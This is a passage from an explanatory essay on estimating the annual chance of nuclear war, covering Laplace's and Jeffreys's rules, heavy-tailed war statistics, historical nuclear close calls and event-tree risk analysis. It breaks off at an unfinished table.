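where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With 81 quiet years this is 1/83, or 1.2%. If the record contains *S* events, the same calculation gives (*S* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession.

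We can get the same answer without calculus. Suppose a computer picks the unknown chance as a random number between 0 and 1, then picks another random number for each year, and a war breaks out in any year whose number is lower than the first one. After 81 quiet years, the first number must be the lowest of the 82 drawn so far. A war will break out next year if the 83rd number is lower than all the others. Any of 83 random numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 83.

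The British scientist Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that would give the same answer whether people stated their beliefs as probabilities, as odds or on some other scale. His prior is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 than Laplace's does. After *n* years without the event, the estimated chance for next year is 1/(2*n* + 2), or 0.6% for the nuclear record.

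The rule of three gives an upper bound on the yearly chance of an event without needing a prior. The bound is the yearly chance *p* at which *n* years without an event would have a 5% probability, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, *p* is about 3/*n*, which is 3.7% for our 81 years. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3.7%, because such a statement needs a prior. With Laplace's prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3.6%, and with Jeffreys's, below about 2.3%.

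| Rule | After *n* quiet years | After 81 quiet years | At least one event in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/(*n* + 2) | 1.2% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 1/(2*n* + 2) | 0.6% | 33% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/*n* | 3.7% | 98% |

The last column shows a common mistake, which is to treat the 1.2% annual chance as constant. A constant 1.2% would give a 70% chance of war within a century, but Laplace's rule gives 55%. The 1.2% is an average over many possible rates, and the estimate will fall if the next few decades are also quiet. After 100 more quiet years, it would be 1 in 183, or about 0.5%.

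### The unit of time and the starting date

Laplace's rule estimates a probability from the number of past trials, but nobody can say whether one trial of nuclear peace lasts a month, a year or a decade. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show how this choice changes the estimate, using a hypothetical region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If one trial is a decade, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If one trial is a year, the chance is 11/21, or about 52%.

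The choice of time unit hardly affects the estimated chance of nuclear war next year, because the record is long compared with one year. Counting in months gives 1.22%, compared with 1.20% when counting in years. The unit matters more over long periods. The estimated chance of a war in the next 81 years is 33% if we treat the whole 81-year record as one trial, and almost 50% if we treat each year as a trial.

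The answers differ because a uniform prior is a different assumption for each unit of time. Counting in years gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, while counting in months gives a 50% chance in the first month, which implies a 92% chance in the first year.

Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that is the same whatever unit time is measured in. If λ is the expected number of events per unit of time, the only such prior is proportional to 1/λ. It works once the record contains at least one event. With no events, it puts so much weight on rates close to zero that the posterior cannot be scaled to add up to one, and the formula implies that the event will never happen.

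For an empty record they therefore divide the time into ever smaller trials. Suppose we split the *T* quiet years into *N* trials. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of *t* more quiet years at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1 + *Nt*/*T*), and as *N* grows this approaches

1/(1 + *t*/*T*).

For the nuclear record, the chance of another year without nuclear war is 81/82, so the chance of war is again 1.2%. Over the next 81 years, the chance of war is exactly 50%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule in effect adds an imaginary event to the record, which makes low rates look less likely than they may be. The rule will do badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

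Their formula removes the choice of unit, but the forecaster still has to choose a starting date.

| Start of the record | Quiet years | Chance of nuclear use next year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945, last use | 81 | 1.2% |
| August 1949, first Soviet test | 77 | 1.3% |
| October 1962, Cuban missile crisis | 64 | 1.5% |
| December 1991, end of the Soviet Union | 35 | 2.8% |
| February 2026, end of the last arms treaty | 10 months | 55% |

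Leaving out the Cold War because the world has been safer since then more than doubles the estimate. The formula uses only the length of the record, and a shorter record has fewer years without the event. The last row is absurd, and is the kind of case Sevilla and Erdil warn about.

A record should also not count an event that the forecaster used to choose the record's starting date. A record of the years since Nagasaki begins with a nuclear attack only because the forecaster chose to start it there, so that attack is not evidence about the rate. If the forecaster had chosen the window for some other reason and it happened to include the bombings of 1945, counted as one event, Sevilla and Erdil's formula would give 2.4%.

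### How far a quiet record should move a belief

A prior of this kind acts like an imaginary record added to the real one. Laplace's prior is equivalent to having already seen one event in two years, and Jeffreys's to having seen half an event in one year. Before any real data, both put the chance of the event at 50% a year, far higher than anyone believes for nuclear war.

Suppose two forecasters each start by estimating that an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. The first is very unsure, with a prior equivalent to one event in 100 years. The second is nearly certain, with a prior equivalent to 50 events in 5,000 years. After 81 years without the event, the first forecaster's estimate is 1/181, or about 0.55%, and the second's is 50/5,081, or about 0.98%.

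| Prior | Imaginary record | Before | After 81 quiet years | After 1,000 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 event in 2 years | 50% | 1.2% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys | Half an event in 1 year | 50% | 0.61% | 0.05% |
| Broad | 1 event in 100 years | 1% | 0.55% | 0.09% |
| Narrow | 50 events in 5,000 years | 1% | 0.98% | 0.83% |

The estimate from the broad prior falls by almost half because the prior includes high rates that the record makes unlikely. That prior puts 95% of its weight between about 0.03% and 3.7% a year. The chance of 81 quiet years is only 8% at a rate of 3% but 92% at 0.1%, so much of the weight moves to the low rates. The narrow prior runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%. The chance of a quiet record is 57% at the low end and 35% at the high end, so the record is only weak evidence for one rate over the other.

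Dynomight's two estimates after 62 years without a nuclear war followed the same pattern. Dynomight thinks the broad prior is right, since the politics that could lead to such a war are too complicated for anyone to be almost sure that the chance is 1%. A thousand years without one would be strong evidence of safety, but 62 justify only a small adjustment.

After 81 years without an event, Jeffreys's rule and the broad prior give nearly the same annual chance, though they began at 50% and 1%. This agreement is little reason to trust the estimate, because a forecaster who began with one event in 1,000 years would now estimate 0.09%.

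### When the hazard has changed

All these rules assume that the hazard rate has been constant, or at least that the past average is a fair guide to next year. Bunn doubts this, partly because the last arms treaty has expired. Wittner (2026), in *Where has all the disarmament gone?*, reports another change, a 19% rise in spending on nuclear weapons in 2025 to a record $119 billion. On the other side, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in November 2026 and repeated that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable, according to Cabello (2026), in *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?*

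One response is to give older years less weight. If a year counts half as much as one 20 years later, the 81 years count as fewer than 28 full years. Laplace's rule then gives 3.4% and the broad prior gives 0.78%. But giving less weight to old quiet years raises the estimate under every rule, even if the forecaster thinks the danger has fallen, so stating the change in danger directly is better. If the broad prior puts the average hazard at 0.55% and the forecaster thinks today's hazard is twice the average, the forecast is 1.1%.

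The hazard might also depend on how long the peace has lasted. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, in which long gaps are far more common than a constant hazard would produce. If this is true of a pair of states, their chance of conflict after 40 quiet years is about half what it was after 20, which would be a reason for optimism. However, a mixture of peaceful and quarrelsome pairs, each with its own constant hazard, can produce a similar pattern. In that case, a long peace is mostly evidence that the pair was peaceful to begin with.

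### Averages that miss the worst wars

The expected number of deaths depends on how bad the event would be as well as how often it happens. A quiet past is a misleading guide to severity, even when the record is complete.

If 999 wars in 1,000 killed 1,000 people each and the other one killed a billion, the true average would be about a million deaths per war. Among historians who each had a record of 100 wars, about 90% would see no billion-death war and calculate an average of 1,000. The other 10% would calculate an average of 10 million or more. The mean of all the historians' estimates would be correct, but most of the estimates would be far too low.

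Wars are like this, though less extreme. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted a standard curve for extreme events to the largest ones and estimated the heaviness of its tail at about 1.5. Any value of 1 or more implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

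To avoid this problem, they stretched the scale of deaths. The death toll of the Second World War, which they put at 73 million, grows by only about half a percent, whereas 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, and the death of all 7.2 billion people alive in 2015 becomes infinity. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale, which has no upper limit, and then converted the result back. They call the resulting average the shadow mean. The shadow mean is unrelated to the anthropic shadow, since it would arise for any small sample with a heavy tail, regardless of who was observing.

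| Smallest conflict included | Average in the record | Shadow mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 deaths | 12.8 million | 36.8 million |
| 145,000 deaths | 17.7 million | 36.9 million |
| 500,000 deaths | 28.8 million | 56.5 million |

These figures scale every conflict to the 2015 population. The true average appears to be two or three times the recorded average. To check whether lost cases could explain the heavy tail, Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to 10% of the larger conflicts, repeating this 100,000 times. The tail parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples.

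The shadow mean is less certain than this suggests. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, so the estimate assumes that the same curve holds for wars five times as deadly as any on record. Nuclear weapons make such wars possible, but a curve fitted mainly to wars fought without them may not describe them.

Cirillo and Taleb argue that the peace since 1945 is too short to show that war has declined. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so a gap of 60 years would happen about half the time even if the risk of war had not changed. Scaling deaths by world population lifts many ancient wars above the 5 million threshold and cuts the average wait to 35 years. A 60-year gap then has a probability of about 18%, which is still not very surprising. In *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, Cirillo concludes that "a relative peace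 of a few decades means nothing statistically".

Quiet years should barely lower the estimated chance of a very large war, but the same isn't true of nuclear use. An average wait of 93 years between very large wars implies roughly 20 of them in 2,000 years. That works like a narrow prior, so 60 quiet years lower the estimated annual chance only from 1.08% to 1.04%. The 81 years without nuclear use count for much more because there are no earlier centuries of nuclear history to weigh against them.

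### Is the peace since 1945 unusual?

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined the same question for wars between states in an analysis published in 2018, which he repeats in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019). His data contain 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He defined the deadliest quarter, those with 26,625 deaths or more, as large wars.

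| Period | Large wars | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large never changed. He kept the start dates of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. Of these histories, 62% had a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and 11% had a period as violent as 1914 to 1939. So unchanging odds can produce both the World Wars and the long peace. In this model, another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening per century, and such wars occur every 161 years on average.

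The 62% is high partly because it includes quiet periods anywhere in the 181 years. If the 24 large wars were spread at random across the whole period, five or fewer would fall in the 64 years after 1939 about 10% of the time. This is more suggestive of a change, but it is still not strong evidence, and it is biased towards finding one because people chose 1939 as the cutoff knowing that the biggest war began then.

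Clauset accepts that his test is weak because there have been so few large wars. The present pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. His results rule out a dramatic change, but not a modest one. He also suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the world total stayed level.

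Other researchers have found changes. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*) looked for dates when the whole distribution of war sizes shifted, without choosing the dates in advance. They used two methods with different weaknesses and trusted a date most when both found it. In the main dataset, which also includes civil wars, both methods found a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Some versions of the data also showed one in 1994. These results support the idea of a long peace, but they could equally mean that the world returned to normal after four exceptionally violent decades.

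Fagan and colleagues summarise a dispute that depends largely on what people count. The change they find in 1994 is clearest when they divide deaths by world population. Clauset rejects this adjustment because it nearly always makes violence appear to decline, and he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no long-term decline in war by any measure he tried, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. He estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, the chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity in battle is about 13% per century.

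A forecaster can also base the imaginary record for a broad prior on conventional wars. Clauset's estimate of one war as large as the Second World War every 161 years gives a rate of about 0.6% a year. This is only a rough guide, because a war of that size might not involve nuclear weapons and a smaller one might. The forecaster must also avoid counting the same quiet years twice. Clauset's data run to 2003, so only the 23 years since then are new evidence, and adding them lowers the estimate to 1/184, or 0.54% a year. Adding all 81 quiet years would lower it to 0.41%, but most of that reduction would come from years already included in Clauset's figure.

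Events since 2003 may matter more than these decimals. There were eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most since the Second World War, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. Most conflicts stay small, but *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) found that a war's yearly death toll is about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall to a tenth. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large. The study found no such tendency in wars between states, but that finding is based on only 18 wars.

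## The record of nuclear close calls

Historians can list wars fairly reliably, because a war that kills thousands of people is hard to hide, but nuclear close calls are harder to list. Most happened in bunkers, command posts or submarines, and the few people who saw them often had reasons to keep quiet. Before using these incidents to estimate a risk, a forecaster needs to know what happened in each one and what kept it from ending in a launch.

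### A submarine near Cuba

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and could not tell whether war had begun. Extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on the Soviet submarines added to the danger, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

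Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gave the account that made the incident famous. In *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), he recalls the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordering his men to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouting "We're going to blast them now!" Savitsky then calmed down, consulted his political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

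In another version, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine in the brigade, told the National Security Archive (2022) that American planes flying low, firing and using searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

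In both versions, Savitsky calls for the torpedo and Arkhipov helps to calm him. The versions differ on where this happened and what delayed it. Ketov was also speaking 50 years later about a boat he had not been on. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov avoids the subject. In a press report that the National Security Archive republished, he says that Savitsky was so dazzled that he "physically could not give any orders". The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident.

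The story became more dramatic when it reached the public. In October 2002 the archive's director told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Some reports said Arkhipov vetoed a launch that the two other officers wanted, but in Orlov's account the captain made the decision himself. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) also cites an interview in which the submarine's communications officer said that the crew never came close to launching on purpose.

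It is not clear whether the crew could have fired without permission. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that all four Soviet submarines had authority to launch independently, but Baum and colleagues found that sources conflict. Still, this is the only one of the five main incidents here in which, by some accounts, an officer with a nuclear weapon under his control called for its use. One calm colleague and perhaps a crowded stairway prevented the launch. Firing a torpedo at a destroyer would have counted as nuclear use, but a general nuclear war would have required further decisions in Washington and Moscow.

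### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computer screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board.

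NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure "could not be replicated". Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

The best evidence on what stopped the alarm is a report from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within about a minute officers noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Senior officers held a conference one level below the one that would have included the president, and judged the warning false in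 under six minutes. Brown wrote that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft.

Other accounts are more alarming than Brown's. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews boarded their planes. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020 show that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the missiles appeared on its screens, that an attack was under way. Brown had detailed information, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

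Brown told Carter that this failure could not recur because NORAD had forbidden connecting the test computer to the main system without warning. That failure did not recur, but three alarms with a different cause followed in May and June 1980. A NORAD computer that normally reported "000" missile launches began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders saw that the sensors showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown admitted that engineers could not reproduce the chip's failure. He warned Carter to expect more false alerts but argued that the people reading the data would catch them.

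### Two scares in the autumn of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was covering another officer's shift at the control centre. According to *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues from the London think tank Chatham House, he doubted the alarm because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not detect the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm and waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. The satellite had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches.

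As far as is known, Soviet leaders would not have launched missiles because of a satellite alarm, so Petrov did not prevent a nuclear war, although popular accounts credit him with doing so. Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. At least three more levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, and an alarm could at most have led to a preliminary order preparing the forces to retaliate. The missiles would have stayed in place until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov could not know what his superiors would do, and his report still took courage.

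Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Relations were unusually bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Soviet intelligence was already running Operation RYAN, a search for signs of a surprise attack, and it feared that an exercise might conceal real preparations. American officials had dropped President Reagan from the exercise because they worried about how his participation would look to Moscow.

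During the exercise, Moscow told its intelligence officers in London, wrongly, that American bases had gone on alert. Baum and colleagues report that Soviet leaders moved to a bunker and that the military put nuclear bombers on runway alert. But Lewis and colleagues cite indications that the chief of the Soviet General Staff had moved to his wartime bunker on 2 November, five days before the exercise started, so the exercise cannot have been the only cause.

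No single person clearly stopped a launch this time. The Soviet leadership waited, the exercise ended on schedule, and American commanders did not respond to the Soviet alert by raising their own. A US presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that relations between the two countries might have been "on a hair trigger". According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the National Security Archive fought for 12 years to obtain the board's report. The report confirms that American officials took the scare seriously, but only Soviet records could show whether anyone in Moscow considered striking first.

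### A rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar picked up a rocket off the coast of Norway. Its flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile that could begin an attack by blinding Russian radar with an electromagnetic pulse. Baum and colleagues write that Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and that President Boris Yeltsin said the next day he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a launch.

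Russian satellites detected no further launches, and the military declared a false alarm. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had notified Russia before the launch, but nobody told the radar operators. If Yeltsin's statement is accurate, this is the only one of the three false alarms that reached a head of state, and by then the safeguards were the satellites and his willingness to wait.

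### Crises since the Cold War

Deliberate confrontations have also continued, several of them between India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, the following year. Baum and colleagues cite a report that Pakistan took nuclear weapons out of storage, but Pervez Musharraf, then head of the Pakistani army, later wrote that the country's delivery system was not operational. In the standoff of 2001 and 2002, Pakistan tested ballistic missiles, and its officials repeated that they might use nuclear weapons if the country's existence was at stake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not fire back.

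In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and air strikes, some on air bases, until a ceasefire on 10 May. That day Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that there was one. Theatrum Belli's *Livre : Pax atomica ?*, a review of a book on deterrence, lists the clash among the reminders of nuclear danger since 2022, along with Russian threats and the American and Israeli operations in Iran.

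Whether the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan was a close call depends on the definition. The two nuclear states attacked each other's bases, but there is little public evidence that either prepared a nuclear weapon. Accounts of the Kargil war still conflict after more than 25 years, so a settled account of the 2025 fighting is unlikely soon.

Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that Vladimir Putin "evidently came close" to using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons to stop a rout of his troops early in the war in Ukraine. It says his generals and pressure from China, India and probably Washington stopped him, but qualifies this with "it seems". The Russian records that could settle the matter are secret.

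### How the lists choose their cases

Forecasters rarely go through the archives themselves. Most rely on a few compilations, which chose their cases for different purposes.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined whether complex organisations can prevent accidents. He concentrated on the American nuclear forces and studied a few failures closely, including the false warnings of the Cuban missile crisis and of 1979 and 1980. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Sagan argued that officials blamed chips and tapes, did not admit that the organisation had failed, and convinced themselves that the system was foolproof. His book is a good source on how American safeguards fail, but he did not intend it as a census of incidents.

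Too Close for Comfort, by Lewis and colleagues, covers 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use. That criterion excludes accidents with weapons and the Berlin crisis of 1961, where they thought strategy had driven the escalation. Four of the 13 date from October and November 1962. Lewis and colleagues warn that their list may be complete or may be "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg".

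Baum and colleagues listed 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start and collected 60 incidents, which illustrate 12 of them. Sorting their entries into four groups shows how much the list mixes together:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation, threats or planning in a war or crisis | 29 |
| False alarms | 15 |
| Accidents, unauthorised use, and attempts by non-state groups to get a bomb | 11 |
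| Unintended escalation in a war or crisis | 5 |

The first group includes the bombing of Japan in 1945, the only actual nuclear war. The third includes an attempt by Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Baum and colleagues chose not to rate how close each incident came to war, because historians disagree. A forecaster who only counts the entries would therefore give the attempted red mercury purchase the same weight as the B-59 incident.

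*Nuclear close calls*, an online encyclopedia article, uses a still broader definition, counting any incident that might have led to at least one nuclear explosion, such as a bomber accidentally dropping its weapons. An accident like that could kill many people, but it matters for forecasting nuclear war mainly if a government might mistake it for an attack.

The compilations also draw on one another. Baum and colleagues used work by Sagan and by Lewis and colleagues, and at least eight of their entries cite Sagan's book. An incident that appears on three lists may therefore have only one original source.

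### Prudence or luck

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais thinks the danger in these stories is exaggerated. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Francis Gavin similarly suggests, in *How Dangerous?* (2020), that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

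The 1979 alarm supports them. Officers at several command posts could compare the display with satellite and radar data, and they found the contradictions within a minute. The safeguards worked as intended. Petrov's alarm also supports the same view, if the Soviet Union really would have waited for explosions before retaliating.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who helped write *Too Close for Comfort*, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He finds some causes of this overconfidence especially strong in France. In *France* (2019), he describes how hard it is to check claims about the French nuclear command. The essay, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) republished, contrasts France with two countries where the public has learned more over time, citizens can request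 secret documents, and independent researchers have developed ways to test official claims.

The two sides differ partly over what counts as a safeguard. Brown praised a design that let human judgement override computer mistakes, so he counted a sensible officer as part of the system. Lewis and colleagues stress that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. A forecaster can decide between the two views by asking whether most officers in the same post would have done the same thing. In 1979 they probably would have, since people in several places independently noticed the anomalies. This is much less certain for B-59. Arkhipov was on board because of his position in the brigade, and the other three submarines, each with its own nuclear torpedo, sailed without him.

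Timing can also make a false alarm more dangerous. Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, American radar operators reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. They had mistaken a satellite for an attack because somebody was running a simulation tape at the same time. The radars that could have checked the report were not operating, and the operators discovered the mistake only after the expected time of impact had passed without an explosion.

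Tertrais has the better case on peacetime false alarms, where there were several independent checks, while Pelopidas has the better case on alarms during a crisis, when checks may be missing and people expect an attack. Chatham House (2022), in a follow-up to Too Close for Comfort, acknowledges that researchers dispute whether certain incidents were close calls. How dangerous the unknown incidents were remains unclear, because Tertrais could examine only known cases and secrecy alone does not show that the hidden ones were worse.

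### Errors in both directions

New documents keep adding incidents to the record. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called William Odom, a White House military aide, to say that a warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom wrote that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The false alarm was little known until the National Security Archive published *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* in 2022. The first of the three alarms of 1980 became public only in 2012.

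The gaps are larger for other countries. Of the 15 false alarms that Baum and colleagues list, ten were American, four were Soviet or Russian, and one was French. In the French case, a bomber took off with a live nuclear weapon in 1966 after a display screen short-circuited. The list has none from China, Britain, Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea. Some of those countries have smaller or simpler warning systems and may have had fewer alarms, but secrecy must explain part of the difference. The Future of Life Institute's *Accidental Nuclear War*, another compilation, covers only declassified American events and says that it is probably very incomplete. Lewis and colleagues add that governments should not look more dangerous merely because they release more information.

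Retelling creates the opposite error. The best-known detail of the 1979 alarm is a phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. The former CIA director Robert Gates repeated Brzezinski's story of the call in a 1996 memoir. In that account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was one minute from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

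Nobody seems sure when Brzezinski received the 3 a.m. call. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) put it on 9 November 1979. Lewis and colleagues put it on 3 June 1980, as does Kimball (2019) in another version of the IPS article. The November date cannot be right for a 3 a.m. call if that alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. Odom's notes from 1980, now public, have raised doubts that the call happened as Brzezinski described, and he may have merged two alarms in his memory. A forecaster who thinks the United States came within a minute of a presidential decision is relying on this one recollection.

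Some other incidents now appear less serious than first reported. In 1952 President Truman claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear ultimatum, but researchers have found no evidence that he issued one. Reports after the 1973 Arab–Israeli war said that the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, had authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons for use against Syria and Egypt. Later testimony indicates that her defence minister proposed a demonstration explosion and that she refused. Small errors can also make an incident sound worse. Beard, a researcher on human extinction, calls Able Archer a "live fire" exercise, although it rehearsed command procedures.

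Estimates of the yearly risk come out too low when secrecy hides some close calls, and too high when retelling makes the known ones seem more dangerous than they were. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

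## From close calls to a yearly probability

Close calls are far more common than nuclear wars, so forecasters can estimate how often they happen. Multiplying that rate by the probability that a close call leads to war gives a yearly risk. If a close call happens every four years and one in 100 leads to war, the chance of war is about 0.25% a year.

### An accident in four steps

Engineers developed this method for disasters that had not happened yet. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman explains it in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* using the supersonic airliner Concorde. Until July 2000 nobody had died in a Concorde crash, so by the simplest statistics it was the safest plane in the world. That month, a tyre hit debris on a runway, burst and ruptured a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed.

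Before the Concorde crash, the plane's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. No Concorde had caught fire and crashed as a result, but engineers could have estimated the chance of that from fuel leaks on other aircraft. Multiplying the rate of tyre failures by the chance of each later step would have given a crash rate, perhaps one high enough to ground the plane.

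An event tree is a diagram of these steps. It starts with an initiating event, such as a burst tyre, and branches wherever things can go well or badly. The chance of each branch depends on what has already happened, and the chance of a whole path is the product of the chances along it. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review requested by Congress, traces both kinds of tree to a 1975 study of American nuclear power plants. Analysts later used the trees to assess the Space Shuttle, but managers did not always act on the results. According to the review, following the recommendations of an existing analysis could have reduced the risk of the accident that destroyed the shuttle Columbia.

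The method is harder to apply to nuclear war because crises vary by degree and nobody can rerun one, whereas engineers can test whether a cooling pump works. Governments may also have fixed whatever caused an old close call, so the committee advises forecasters to check that each incident is still relevant before counting it.

### Why counting close calls adds little

Suppose there have been *N* close calls in *T* years and none led to war. Their rate is *N*/*T* a year. If the forecaster knows nothing else about the escalation probability, and gives every value between 0 and 1 equal weight, Laplace's rule works for close calls just as it did for years. The chance that the next one escalates is 1/(*N* + 2), so the yearly risk is

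(*N*/*T*) × 1/(*N* + 2) = *N*/((*N* + 2)*T*).

| Close calls in 81 years | Close calls per year | Chance that the next one escalates | Yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 33% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 14% | 0.88% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 1.12% |
| 60 | 0.74 | 1.6% | 1.19% |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 0.1% | 1.23% |

Laplace's rule gave 1.2% from the 81 quiet years alone, and adding 60 close calls from the archives barely changes that estimate. Tripling the number of close calls from 20 to 60 triples their rate, but it also cuts the estimated chance that each one escalates by nearly two thirds, because 40 more incidents ended safely. Jeffreys's prior gives about 0.6% with either 20 or 60 close calls, the same as it gave from the quiet years.

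A newly declassified false alarm shows that alarms are more frequent than we thought, but also that people have stopped more of them, so it isn't necessarily bad news.

The number of close calls matters more when the forecaster has other evidence about how likely a close call is to escalate. Suppose someone starts with a prior equivalent to having seen one escalation in 100 close calls. Twenty harmless close calls then give a yearly risk of 0.21%, and 60 give 0.46%. But the extra information comes from whatever justified the prior, so the forecaster has to look at how dangerous the incidents were.

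### Judging each incident

Suppose there have been 20 close calls in 81 years, and the forecaster cannot decide whether each had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war.

| Chance that each close call escalates | Yearly risk | Chance of coming through all 20 | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
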